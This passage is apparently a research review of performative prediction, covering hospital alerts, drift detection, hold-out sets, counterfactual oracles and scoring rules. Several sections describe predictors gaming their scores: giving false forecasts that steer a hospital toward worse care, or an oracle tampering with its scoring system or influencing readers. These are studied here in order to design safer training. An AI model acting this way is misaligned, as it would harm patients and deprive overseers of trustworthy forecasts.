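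In their earlier work on performative drift, Gower-Winter and colleagues tested two popular detectors on simulated data in which each correct prediction made similar cases more common later. In tests with a simple classifier, the ADWIN detector monitored the inputs and reliably detected the change at all but the weakest setting, but it did not identify the cause. DDM, which monitors the error rate, never detected the drift in those tests because the feedback did not make the classifier less accurate.

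A developer who monitors errors will therefore tend to notice predictions that defeat themselves and miss predictions that fulfil themselves.

### A hospital alert that works

Suppose a hospital's model forecasts each patient's risk of deteriorating and alerts doctors when the forecast is 15% or more. Under ordinary care, one group of patients has a 20% risk. The model correctly forecasts 20%, and the doctors respond to the alerts by treating these patients early, which cuts their risk to 12%.

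The hospital's records now show 20% forecasts for patients who deteriorate 12% of the time, so the model appears to overpredict. If the developer retrains it on those records, it learns to forecast 12%. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop, the doctors return to ordinary care, and the risk goes back to 20%. Out of every 1,000 such patients, 80 more deteriorate than before the retraining. The next retraining restores the 20% forecast, so the alerts resume and the risk falls to 12% again.

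| Stage | Forecast | Alert | True risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hospital uses the model | 20% | No | 20% | 0.160 |
| In use | 20% | Yes | 12% | 0.112 |
| After retraining | 12% | No | 20% | 0.166 |
| After retraining again | 20% | Yes | 12% | 0.112 |

A standard calculation of staleness cost would favor retraining here, even though retraining is harmful. On the records from the period with alerts, the old model scores 0.112 and a refreshed model that forecasts 12% scores 0.106, so the old model seems to have a staleness cost of 0.006. But once the refreshed model is in use, its score worsens to 0.166, because the fall in risk depended on the old model's alerts.

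Now suppose the alerts have no effect, and a better drug has reached every patient and cut the risk to 12%. The records look the same as before, but this time the developer should retrain.

| What happened | Risk with an alert | Risk without an alert | Should the developer retrain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts prompted treatment | 12% | 20% | No |
| A better drug reached everyone | 12% | 12% | Yes |

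The records contain only the risk with an alert, because every patient in the group received one.

The harm from retraining depends on the alert threshold. If the hospital sent alerts at 10%, the retrained model's forecast of 12% would still trigger them and would stay accurate. But it could mislead a doctor who reads it as the patient's risk without intervention. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) gives the example of EuroSCORE2, a heart-risk score. A new version fitted directly to current records would estimate a patient's risk after a doctor had seen the existing score and possibly acted on it.

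Self-fulfilling forecasts don't create pressure to retrain, because the outcomes match the predictions. For example, when doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, the records match the forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies which models cause harm while their performance holds up. It also finds that a model may become worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients because its use is helping patients.

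### How large is the effect in hospitals?

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the retraining loop with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths, and simulated its use in the following period. They changed the outcome from death to survival for a share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, as if an alert had saved them, and then retrained the model on the altered records.

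Even when alerts saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients, retraining the model once made it considerably worse. With the alert threshold set to flag 90% of patients who die, its specificity (the share of survivors it leaves unflagged) fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random patient who dies above a random survivor) fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the example above.

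The drop in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 probably overstates the typical effect of alerts. The comparison model, which had no influence on patients, had a specificity of 0.44 in that period but averaged 0.60 over all periods, so specificity varies a lot even without alerts. Averaged over all periods, a 5% rate of successful alerts lowered it from 0.60 to 0.48. The simulation also changed the outcome from survival to death for up to 1% of the patients the model had correctly cleared, to represent neglect of patients without an alert. Such deaths are hard to predict and may explain part of the loss. In the version published in a medical journal, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The drop to 0.27 is at the top of that range.

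A study of a deployed model found a smaller effect. Since October 2020, CHARTwatch has predicted which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) used surveys and chart reviews for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented deterioration. Of the rates they simulated, 10% was closest to that estimate. They then simulated retraining and found that contamination from the model's own alerts lowered its AUC (the same measure as AUROC) by less than 2% at any one retraining. The losses added up over successive retrainings, whereas in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues performance levelled off after two or three.

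The drift can also come from somebody else's predictor. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first used a model to prevent kidney injuries and later trained a new model to predict deaths. Preventing kidney injuries also prevented some deaths, which changed the outcomes the new model learned from. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when 5% of the kidney model's correct alerts worked, and to 0.54 when half did. The new model's developer would see this as outside drift, since the new model's own predictions had not caused it.

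### Correcting the records for treatment

The same problem affects anyone who checks whether a deployed model is still accurate. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose true performance stayed constant while its alerts led to more treatment. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the model's observed sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes it catches) was off by about 40% of its true value, and the observed share of its alerts that were right was off by about 65%. They warn that a hospital could respond by updating or abandoning a model that works.

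They propose a correction based on the model's effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes:

true share of alerts that were right = observed share − (effect of the model on the overall rate) / (share of patients with alerts)

In the hospital example, suppose 10% of all patients receive alerts. Treatment cuts their risk by 8 percentage points, so the model lowers the overall rate by 0.8 points. The corrected share is

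0.12 − (−0.008) / 0.10 = 0.20

which is the risk that the model forecast. If a better drug had lowered everyone's risk and the alerts had no effect, the correction would be zero and the share would stay at 12%.

To use the formula, the hospital must know how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it because of the model. Without a trial, it has to estimate the treatment's effect from records in which sicker patients may have been more likely to get treatment. Ansari and colleagues assume that the hospital has measured every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, and they acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. The method also covers only yes/no outcomes, one prediction per patient, and models that influence doctors only through alerts.

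Ansari and colleagues caution that a simpler approach, adding the treatment to the model's inputs, can make matters worse. If sicker patients usually get the treatment, the model may learn to associate it with higher risk and raise the forecast for the patients whose risk has fallen.

Feng and colleagues show in *Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity* that monitoring can remain valid if it tracks performance among comparable patients instead of overall. For this to work, either treated and untreated patients must be alike after accounting for their recorded characteristics, or the bias from treatment must stay constant over time. According to Ansari and colleagues, simulations suggest that this procedure becomes less effective as doctors trust the model more, which is also when the model has the most influence.

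### CheckerBoard detection

A developer can avoid many of these assumptions by running an experiment. The method that Gower-Winter and colleagues propose, CheckerBoard detection, temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a pattern that has nothing to do with the truth. For a lender, it would work like this:

1. Split applicants into two groups by one input, such as low and high income.
2. Predict that everyone in one group will repay and that everyone in the other will default.
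3. After a fixed number of applicants, called the trial length, swap the two predictions. Swap them again after every trial.
4. Compare the first 100 applicants in each trial with the last 100. For each predicted class, record the change in the share of predictions that were right and the change in the share that were wrong.
5. After the last trial, compare the two sets of changes with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be larger than those in the other. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a detection.

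Suppose correct predictions attract more applicants of the same kind. In a typical trial, the share of correct predictions might rise from 50% to 60%, and the share of wrong ones fall to 40%. Because this happens whichever way round the predictions are, the test detects a consistent difference.

An outside trend usually produces no such pattern. If a recession makes low-income applicants steadily less likely to repay, the share of correct predictions rises in trials where the prediction is default and falls in trials where it is repayment. Over many trials, these changes cancel. They may not cancel if the world changes faster than the predictions swap, or if a cluster of cases drifts from one group to the other within a trial.

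In the simulations, each run had 100,000 cases, usually in trials of 1,000, and the researchers repeated each setting 50 times. Longer trials gave the feedback more time to build up and raised the detection rate at every drift strength. Short trials rarely detected weak drift. Here are the detection rates for two variants of the experiment:

| Drift strength | Predictions make similar cases rarer | Only one class responds to predictions |
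|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

When predictions had the weakest influence tested, the method raised an alarm no more often than when they had none. Across the experiments, false detections occurred in 0% to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard this as low, but a test with a threshold of 0.01 should give a false detection only about 1% of the time for each class. A developer should therefore measure the method's false-detection rate on simulated data before acting on an alarm.

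Detection also became much weaker as a real model made more of the predictions. With a simple classifier that caused its own drift, the detection rate fell from 100% when the checkerboard made every prediction to 58% when the classifier made a quarter of them and 4% when it made half. The classifier had quickly pushed the data into a steady state where the mix of cases no longer changed, which left little drift to detect. A finer checkerboard restored the rate to 100% when the classifier made a quarter of the predictions, but only to 12% when it made half. The test therefore works best before or soon after deployment. A predictor that has been in use for years may cause no further drift even though it still strongly influences its surroundings.

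The method deliberately makes wrong predictions. If half of all applicants repay, the checkerboard is wrong about half the time, so the lender loses money on bad loans and turns away good customers. In a hospital, it would send alerts for healthy patients and miss some sick ones. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that such cases need another method.

Nobody has yet tested CheckerBoard detection on real performative drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues found no data sets known to contain it, so they added simulated feedback to real data on drinking water, loans and credit-card fraud. The method worked almost perfectly on the water and loan data, except when the simulated feedback was weakest. It failed on the fraud data, in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent, so it may also fail on other rare events, such as bank failures and wars.

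The method also needs a long stream of similar cases, because it looks for later changes in which cases arrive. It would miss the effect of the hospital's alerts, which change the outcome for the patient concerned but not who arrives next.

### Randomising the alerts

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) deals with predictions that change the outcome of the case they describe. The method assigns predictions at random and uses a standard statistical test, such as chi-squared, to compare the outcomes. Comparing patients who received high forecasts from the working model with those who received low ones would not be enough, because the two groups differed to begin with.

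Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 patients with a 20% risk and sends alerts for a random half. If alerts prompt effective treatment, about 60 of the 500 patients with alerts deteriorate, compared with 100 of the 500 without. If instead a better drug had reached everyone, about 60 patients in each half would deteriorate. The test needs a fair number of patients. A difference between 60 and 100 out of 500 would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tries, but a difference between 6 and 10 out of 50 could easily be chance.

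To run this test, the hospital has to withhold useful alerts from some patients, which becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. But it may not have to repeat the trial for every new version of the model. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which developers can use data from one earlier trial to estimate, or at least put limits on, the effect of an updated model.

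### Can existing records answer the causal question?

The quantity that separates the two kinds of drift is

E[Y | x, do(prediction)]

This is the average outcome for cases with features x if someone sets the prediction to a chosen value. The "do" distinguishes setting a prediction from observing the one the model made. For the hospital's patients, this average is 12% if the prediction triggers an alert and 20% if it does not. If the function stays the same while outcomes change, the cause must be either the predictor's own forecasts or a change in the mix of cases. If the function itself changes, something outside the predictor has changed how outcomes arise.

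Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when a developer can learn this function from existing records. The records must include the predictions, which many data sets leave out. Even then, the developer generally cannot learn it if the model always gives the same prediction for the same features. Suppose the outcome is

y = 0.5x + 0.4 × prediction

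and the deployed model always predicts x. The records then show y = 0.9x. They fit equally well with a world in which the prediction has no effect and x alone determines the outcome. The two explanations disagree only about what would happen under a different model.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions under which the records can be enough.

- The predictions contain some randomness. Similar cases then receive different predictions, and the developer can compare their outcomes. The records show the effect only of predictions that the model had some chance of making.
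- The model is more complex than the direct link between features and outcome. If the model above predicted x + x², the records would show y = 0.9x + 0.4x². A developer who knows that the direct link is a straight line can attribute the curve to the predictions and recover the effect of 0.4.
- The predictions come in separate steps, such as alert or no alert, while the underlying risk varies smoothly. Patients just below and just above the 15% threshold have nearly the same risk under ordinary care. If 15% of those just below deteriorate and only 9% of those just above do, the alert lowers the risk by about 6 points.

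The second and third conditions also require the prediction's effect to be separate from the effect of the features, so that an alert lowers the risk by the same amount for everyone. But in the hospital example, the alert lowers the risk by 6 points at the threshold and by 8 points for patients at 20%, so the comparison at the threshold is reliable only for patients near it.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on census data with simulated influence. They trained a second model to predict outcomes and checked how well it did under a new predictor. Under each of the three conditions, it did about as well as a model trained on data from the new predictor's deployment, provided it received the old predictions as an input. When none of the conditions held, adding the old predictions made it perform worse.

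The analysis assumes that a prediction affects only the case it concerns and does not change which cases arrive. A forecast about one bank could easily violate the first assumption by frightening the customers of another.

Language models that forecast events may already meet the randomness condition, because they usually sample their answers. A developer who publishes and records one sampled forecast per question has a small natural experiment on how forecasts affect outcomes. But if the samples for a question range from 55% to 65%, the records cannot show what would have happened after a forecast of 90%.

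### Events that happen only once

Developers cannot observe a single world event both with and without the forecast. Suppose a developer publishes a model's forecast of a 90% chance of a run on a bank, and the run happens. Perhaps the run was 90% likely anyway, or perhaps it was 10% likely until the forecast appeared. Under both explanations, the run had a 90% chance after publication, so its occurrence does not favour either one.

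Developers can't tell from a long record of accurate forecasts whether their predictor influenced the outcomes. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find predictions that match the outcomes on average, however strongly people respond to them, if it may choose some of them at random. Anyone who looked at the results might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence. In the earlier start-up example, the 50% forecast was perfectly accurate even though forecasts strongly influenced the outcome.

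A developer can still estimate the average effect of publishing its forecasts by pooling many events. It could publish forecasts for a random half of its questions, keep the rest private, and compare how often the events happen in each half. To have an 80% chance of detecting that publication raises the probability of an event from 50% to 58%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 600 questions in each half. If publication raised the probability by only 2 points, it would need about 9,800 in each half.

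An average can also hide large effects. If publication makes half the events 8 points more likely and the other half 8 points less likely, the average effect is zero. The developer can partly avoid this by deciding in advance which forecasts people are likely to fulfil and which they are likely to defeat, then analysing each group separately. Keeping a forecast private also changes little if another company publishes nearly the same number.

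Where pooling is impossible, a developer can look for signs that people reacted to the prediction. If bond prices jump within minutes of an interest rate forecast, traders probably read it. But traders may have learned something new from the forecast about the central bank's decision even if the forecast did not affect that decision. To show that it did, someone would have to find out whether the bank's committee had read the forecast and what its members would have decided otherwise.

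## Which ways of updating keep a predictor current without rewarding its influence?

No known method keeps a predictor fully current while keeping every effect of its forecasts out of its training. The best compromise is probably to withhold a random sample of forecasts from everyone and train the predictor on those. The outcomes are recent and the withheld forecasts cannot have affected them, but users lose some forecasts they wanted. An easier option is to refresh the model on new text and correct its calibration. Training can then reward influence only slightly, but the update can miss a change confined to one subject.

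Most of the methods below do more to stop training from rewarding influence than to keep its effects out of the data.

| Method | Drift it can mend | Outcome feedback that enters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate old weights | Only trends that continue | None from after the last training date | Often less accurate than the latest weights |
| Refresh on new text | Stale facts and some changed mappings | Outcomes reported in the text, but no scores for forecasts | Computing, and a lag before release |
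| Fit two calibration parameters | Errors shared by all subjects | A few hundred outcomes, reduced to two numbers | Little delay, but errors in single subjects remain |
| Train on unread forecasts | Any, for the kinds of question withheld | Outcomes of withheld forecasts only | Lost forecasts, slow learning, and errors once people read the forecasts |
| Train on outcomes out of reach | Drift in subjects such as weather | All outcomes in those subjects | Drift in other subjects remains |
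| Score predictors against each other | Any, for the actions people take | All outcomes of those actions | At least two predictors, and strong assumptions |
| Retrain on all outcomes | Any, mixed with the predictor's own effects | All | Little delay, but distorted forecasts and possibly a reward for influence |

### Extrapolating old weights

A developer who has kept earlier versions of a model could try to predict the next version from them. The simplest method continues the latest change in the weights, θ:

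predicted weights = θ_now + α(θ_now − θ_before)

Setting α = 0 leaves the weights where they are, and α = 1 moves them as far again as they moved in the last period. The method uses no new outcomes, so forecasts published since the last training date cannot affect it.

Madaan and colleagues tested this method and several ways of averaging past weights on news text, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook photographs. None consistently beat the latest weights. For news summaries, they even chose α using future data, which a real developer would not have. The best value was often below one and sometimes negative, meaning that moving the weights backwards worked better than moving them forwards.

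Shrinking all the latest weights by a single factor improved results on news text, but not on the other data sets. Madaan and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced overconfidence, so it doesn't show that the method anticipated any change in the world. Extrapolation has little chance of anticipating a sudden change, such as a central bank adopting a new policy next spring, because last year's changes in the weights contain no information about it.

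### Refreshing on new text

A developer can instead continue training the model to predict the next word of recent text. This can update facts and some links between evidence and outcomes without scoring the model's forecasts. How far the model falls behind between refreshes depends on the lag and interval discussed earlier.

Some of the new text may repeat the model's own forecasts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simplified case in which a share λ of the training text comes from the previous model and the rest from a fixed, real source. If P* is the real distribution and P_t is the model's, the next model learns

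P_t+1 = (1 − λ)P* + λP_t

Each refresh therefore multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by λ. If 30% of the text comes from the model (λ = 0.3), an error of 10 percentage points falls to 3 points after one refresh and 0.9 after two. The error fades much more slowly if the developer keeps all the old text. When each refresh adds equal amounts of real and generated text to the pool, the total number of refreshes must grow roughly 100-fold to cut the error tenfold.

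The formula assumes the real text does not depend on the model. An accurate report of a bank run is real text even if a forecast helped cause the run, and a model trained on it may learn to expect more such runs.

### Correcting only the calibration

The smallest update leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts its finished forecasts. A common form has two parameters, a and b:

logit(new forecast) = a + b × logit(old forecast)

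Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Increasing a raises every forecast. A value of b below one moves forecasts towards 50%. For example, with a = 0 and b = 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%. The developer can fit both numbers quickly. On 400 independent questions with forecasts near 50%, the average error has a standard error of only about 2.5 percentage points.

A calibration layer with two parameters, a and b, can hardly encode a strategy for influencing events. Such a strategy would have to pick out the events that a forecast could change and push each one in a useful direction, but the layer receives only the forecast probability, so it makes the same change to a 60% forecast of a bank run as to a 60% forecast of rain. If the developer rounds a and b to one of 100 values each, the layer has 10,000 possible settings, or about 13 bits of information, whereas a language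 model has billions of weights.

A crude form of influence is still possible if the developer chooses a and b by testing them on live forecasts. In the start-up example, where a published forecast p leads to a success rate of 0.2 + 0.6p, a forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.248. A very high b would raise that forecast to nearly 100%, which scores 0.20, so live testing would favour the high b. Fitting the layer to recorded forecasts and outcomes avoids this. Of the start-ups with a 60% forecast, 56% succeed, so the fit lowers the forecast to 56%.

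In the hospital example, a layer fitted to records from when the alerts were working would still lower the forecasts and stop the alerts, just as full retraining would.

Nor can the layer mend a changed mapping in one subject. Suppose a model gives many events an 80% chance and is right about all of them except interest rate rises, which now happen only 40% of the time. If these make up 5% of the events, the overall success rate is

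0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%

The layer therefore lowers all the forecasts to about 78%. The interest rate forecasts are still 38 points too high, and the others are now 2 points too low. The average extra Brier loss falls only from 0.0080 to 0.0076.

A separate layer for central-bank questions would do better. With a = −1.1 and b = 0.5, it would turn forecasts of 80% into 40% and leave forecasts of 10%, which are still correct, unchanged. But the developer would need enough central-bank outcomes to fit it, and these arrive slowly. If the bank began to respond to unemployment instead of inflation, even this layer would fail, because two meetings with the same original forecast could need different corrections.

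### Training on forecasts nobody read

To learn a changed mapping without rewarding influence, a developer can train on outcomes that the model's forecast had no chance to affect. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design called the counterfactual oracle. (An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions.) It works like this:

1. The developer asks a question whose answer an automated system can check later.
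2. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random draw decides whether people may read the answer.
4. Usually they may. The system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and then people read the answer.
5. Occasionally they may not. The automated system waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule.

If E is the event that the answer stays hidden, and I_E is 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

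R = I_E × score(answer, outcome)

The best answer is therefore the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the design as having two modes. The answer can affect the world but not the reward in "read mode", and the reward but not the world in "reward mode", so the oracle can't earn a reward by changing the world through its readers.

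The online essay *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes a machine-learning version of this. The developer keeps updating the model, but only on randomly chosen cases in which its output stayed hidden until the outcome was known. The model can therefore adapt to drift, but according to the essay, it might perform very badly while it adjusts.

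The forecasts can be wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company made its normal profit if the prediction stayed hidden, but 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the prediction if people read it. A company that would normally make 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. An accurate published prediction would have been 10.5. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

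For warnings, a forecast that leaves out readers' reactions may be more useful than an accurate one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them stop the predicted events from happening. The paper also proposes a variant in which forecasts are hidden only in the system's internal model of the world. This avoids withholding real forecasts from users, but it also removes the real outcomes that could correct the system after the world changes.

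### Hold-out sets in medicine

Hospitals can use the same idea. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the risk score from a random group of patients and training the next version of the score on them. Its main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Women in that group would receive the best ordinary care, and their results would show the risk without the score's influence.

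The hospital cannot simply use patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors may have left them untreated because their scores were low, or for reasons nobody recorded, so these patients may differ from the others.

A larger hold-out set makes the new score more accurate but leaves more patients without one. If N is the number of patients and n is the number held out, the total cost is

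k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost to a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost to a patient whose score came from n held-out patients. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, k₁ is 0.04 extra bad outcomes and k₂(n) is 4/n. Holding out 100 patients leads to 400 extra bad outcomes, which is no better than giving nobody a score. Holding out 1,000 leads to 76, the minimum, and holding out 5,000 leads to 204.

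Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with well-chosen hold-out sizes and update intervals, the total extra cost grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. Under the same assumptions, the extra cost grows at least in proportion to N if the hospital never updates the score or updates it on patients whose care the score influenced. With hold-out sets, eight times as many patients would mean about half the extra cost per patient. The proof assumes, among other things, that risks drift gradually and that harm is proportional to the score's squared error.

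Doctors can undermine the method by learning how the score works and applying the same reasoning to patients who have no score. The method also can't be used where every patient must have a score.

### Objections to the counterfactual oracle

Training only on withheld forecasts slows learning. The daily training system described earlier collected about 320 usable questions a day. If its developer withheld 5% of the forecasts and published the rest, only 16 questions a day would be available for training, and collecting 2,500 would take about five months instead of eight days.

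Even when one predictor's forecast is hidden, another forecaster can influence the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. If people read the second answer, the outcome no longer shows what would have happened without a forecast. A comment on the online essay raises the same problem for competing companies. Each company may hide some of its forecasts while its rivals publish similar ones, so the models could learn from one another's influence. Another commenter asked for a concrete example, and the concern remains hypothetical.

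A different objection is that a sufficiently capable oracle might tamper with the scoring system, which is itself part of the world, instead of predicting well. The oracle might also learn to pursue rewards on future questions, and then a reward of zero on the present one would not remove its incentive to influence people. The design removes a particular incentive from the reward, but the developer still has to check what the trained model pursues.

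A model trained on hidden answers also learns little about actions that people take only after reading an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The system can score a hidden answer only if someone tests the treatment anyway.

The hardest practical problem is choosing which forecasts to withhold. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano argues for choosing training cases at random after the model has answered. If the model cannot predict the choice, the training questions cannot differ noticeably from the others. But people may refuse to go without the forecasts they need most.

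Suppose a developer's model answers 900 routine questions and 100 important ones each month. If the developer withholds a random 10% of the forecasts from customers, about ten of them will be important. If customers insist on seeing all the important forecasts, the withheld set will contain only routine ones. The model may then keep misjudging important questions, such as those about a bank's new policy, even as its training results improve.

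As a compromise, the developer could withhold 2% of the important forecasts and give each withheld forecast 50 times its normal weight in training. That would yield only about two withheld forecasts a month. Even if both were about the same bank's policy, collecting the 92 cases needed to estimate a 40% rate to within 10 percentage points would take nearly four years. Making a second, private forecast for each important question would not help, because the published forecast could still affect the outcome.

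### Outcomes beyond a forecast's reach

A developer can publish every forecast and still avoid rewarding influence by training only on outcomes that the forecasts cannot change. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest oracles would predict only such outcomes. Weather is the obvious choice, and a forecast of tomorrow's temperature can be checked within a day.

The developer has to sort questions by outcome as well as by subject, because a forecast of heavy snow doesn't change the snowfall but can change how many flights an airline cancels. Questions may be acceptable if the forecast has very little influence on the outcome. By the bound given earlier for yes/no forecasts, if raising a forecast by 10 points changes the true chance by at most 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast is off by no more than 1 point.

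Armstrong and O'Rourke would also allow some questions whose outcomes respond to the answer, as long as publishing the answer does not change which answer scores best. For example, a forecast that names the fastest-growing company may bring that company more customers, but if the company would have grown fastest anyway, the right answer stays the same.

Training on weather can update a model's knowledge of the weather and may improve its general calibration, but it cannot teach the model how a central bank now responds to inflation. A model that was never trained on influential forecasts could also behave unexpectedly when people ask it for one.

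### Scoring predictors against each other

A predictor can also affect its score by influencing which action people choose, as in the earlier Covid-19 example. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes patients with a 90% chance of dying under ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. Suppose a predictor forecasts the risk under each kind of care, the hospital picks the kind with the lower predicted risk, and only the forecast for that kind is scored.

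If the predictor is honest, the hospital gives extra care and the expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the predictor falsely forecasts a 95% risk with extra care, the hospital chooses ordinary care, and the honest 90% forecast for ordinary care has an expected score of 0.09. The predictor gets a better score, more patients die, and nobody tests the false forecast. As Hudson recounts, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single predictor can prevent this in general unless it accounts for which outcomes the decision maker prefers.

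Hudson's solution is to score two predictors against each other:

reward of predictor 1 = loss of predictor 2 − loss of predictor 1

If both predictors are honest, both receive zero whichever care the hospital chooses, because a more predictable outcome lowers both losses equally. Suppose predictor 1 gives the false 95% forecast while predictor 2 honestly forecasts 20%, and the hospital averages the two. The average risk with extra care is 57.5%, still below 90%, so the hospital gives extra care. Predictor 1's expected reward is −(0.95 − 0.20)² = −0.56.

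Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium, meaning that neither predictor could do better by changing only its own forecasts, and that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. This theorem covers two predictors whose forecasts the decision maker averages. A version for any number of predictors requires the decision maker to use only the most favourable forecast for each action. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum rules of this kind can work without building in the decision maker's preferences, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

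The main assumption is that every predictor has access to the true probabilities. Suppose predictor 2 has no information and always forecasts 50%, so its expected loss is 0.25 whatever happens. If predictor 1 forecasts the true probabilities, it scores 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it again forecasts a 95% risk with extra care, the average forecasts are 72.5% with extra care and 70% without. The hospital then chooses ordinary care, and predictor 1 scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which restores the incentive to mislead.

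The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a diner compares restaurants but not dishes, a forecast of a bad meal could still sway them towards a cheap dish. Long lists are manageable because the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, so about ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions. But the theorem covers only influence on the chosen action, and not, for example, a published forecast that frightens a bank's customers directly.

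Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, where the training deliberately rewarded models for steering the decision maker's choice. Accuracy across all the actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving with zero-sum scoring, but without it accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. In a second experiment, zero-sum scoring between two slightly different forecasts from the same model eliminated learned manipulation faster than removing the reward for it did. No one has yet shown that this works for language models forecasting real events.

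### Retraining on every outcome

When a developer retrains on all outcomes, supervised training still does not reward the model's influence, but the outcomes include it. Hardt describes what this training converges to when the average outcome is the sum of a part s that does not depend on the forecast and a part that is β times the forecast. If β is between −1 and 1, repeated retraining leads to

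final forecast = s / (1 − β)

For the start-ups, s is 0.2 and β is 0.6, so the final forecast is 50%. Another group with s = 0.1 and the same β would end up at 25%. The predictor's influence multiplies both forecasts by 2.5 but keeps them in the right order. Hardt therefore argues that retraining recovers the ranking of cases better than their absolute levels.

The ranking can also fail if forecasts influence some cases more than others. A third group with s = 0.3 and β = 0.2 would end at 37.5%, below the first group's 50%, even though its prospects apart from the forecast are better. A single two-parameter calibration layer could not correct this, because it preserves the order of forecasts when b is positive.

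Hardt also shows that a developer can use two rounds of retraining to measure the predictor's influence. In the start-up example, the forecast falls from 90% to 74% and then to 64.4%. Dividing the second change (−9.6 points) by the first (−16 points) gives β = 0.6.

But the calculation works only if nothing else changes between the rounds. If better economic conditions raise s from 0.20 to 0.25 before the second round, the last forecast is 69.4% instead of 64.4%. The developer would then estimate β as 4.6/16, or about 0.29, less than half its true value. Randomly withholding some forecasts, as described earlier, avoids this confusion.

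## Does the demand for current predictions defeat proposals for frozen or non-agentic predictors?

Demand for current predictions would defeat a proposal never to update a predictor, but the main proposals let developers retrain on newer data. The strictest of them, however, forbids scoring or choosing a model by how its published forecasts turned out. Competition could erode that rule where conditions change quickly and people act on forecasts.

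### What the proposals require

The simplest proposal is the oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. In an essay on how oracles generalise, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein mainly consider one that learns from historical data, where its answers cannot have affected the outcomes. Its developer can keep it current by training a successor on a longer history. The counterfactual oracle described earlier learns from live events, but only those where nobody saw its forecast in time to affect the outcome.

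*Conditioning Predictive Models* starts from a generative model, such as a language model. The user describes a situation in the prompt, and the model predicts what would follow. For example, a user could describe a world in which nobody publishes inflation forecasts and ask for next year's inflation rate. The prompt can also include this week's news, so the model can account for recent events without retraining.

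*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI, which would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. The system trains on a fixed dataset, gets no feedback from the outside world and keeps no memory between questions. The design still allows updates in separate rounds, because in scientific work people would run experiments, add the results to the dataset and repeat the cycle.

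Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn the idea into formal requirements. The predictor should approximate

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

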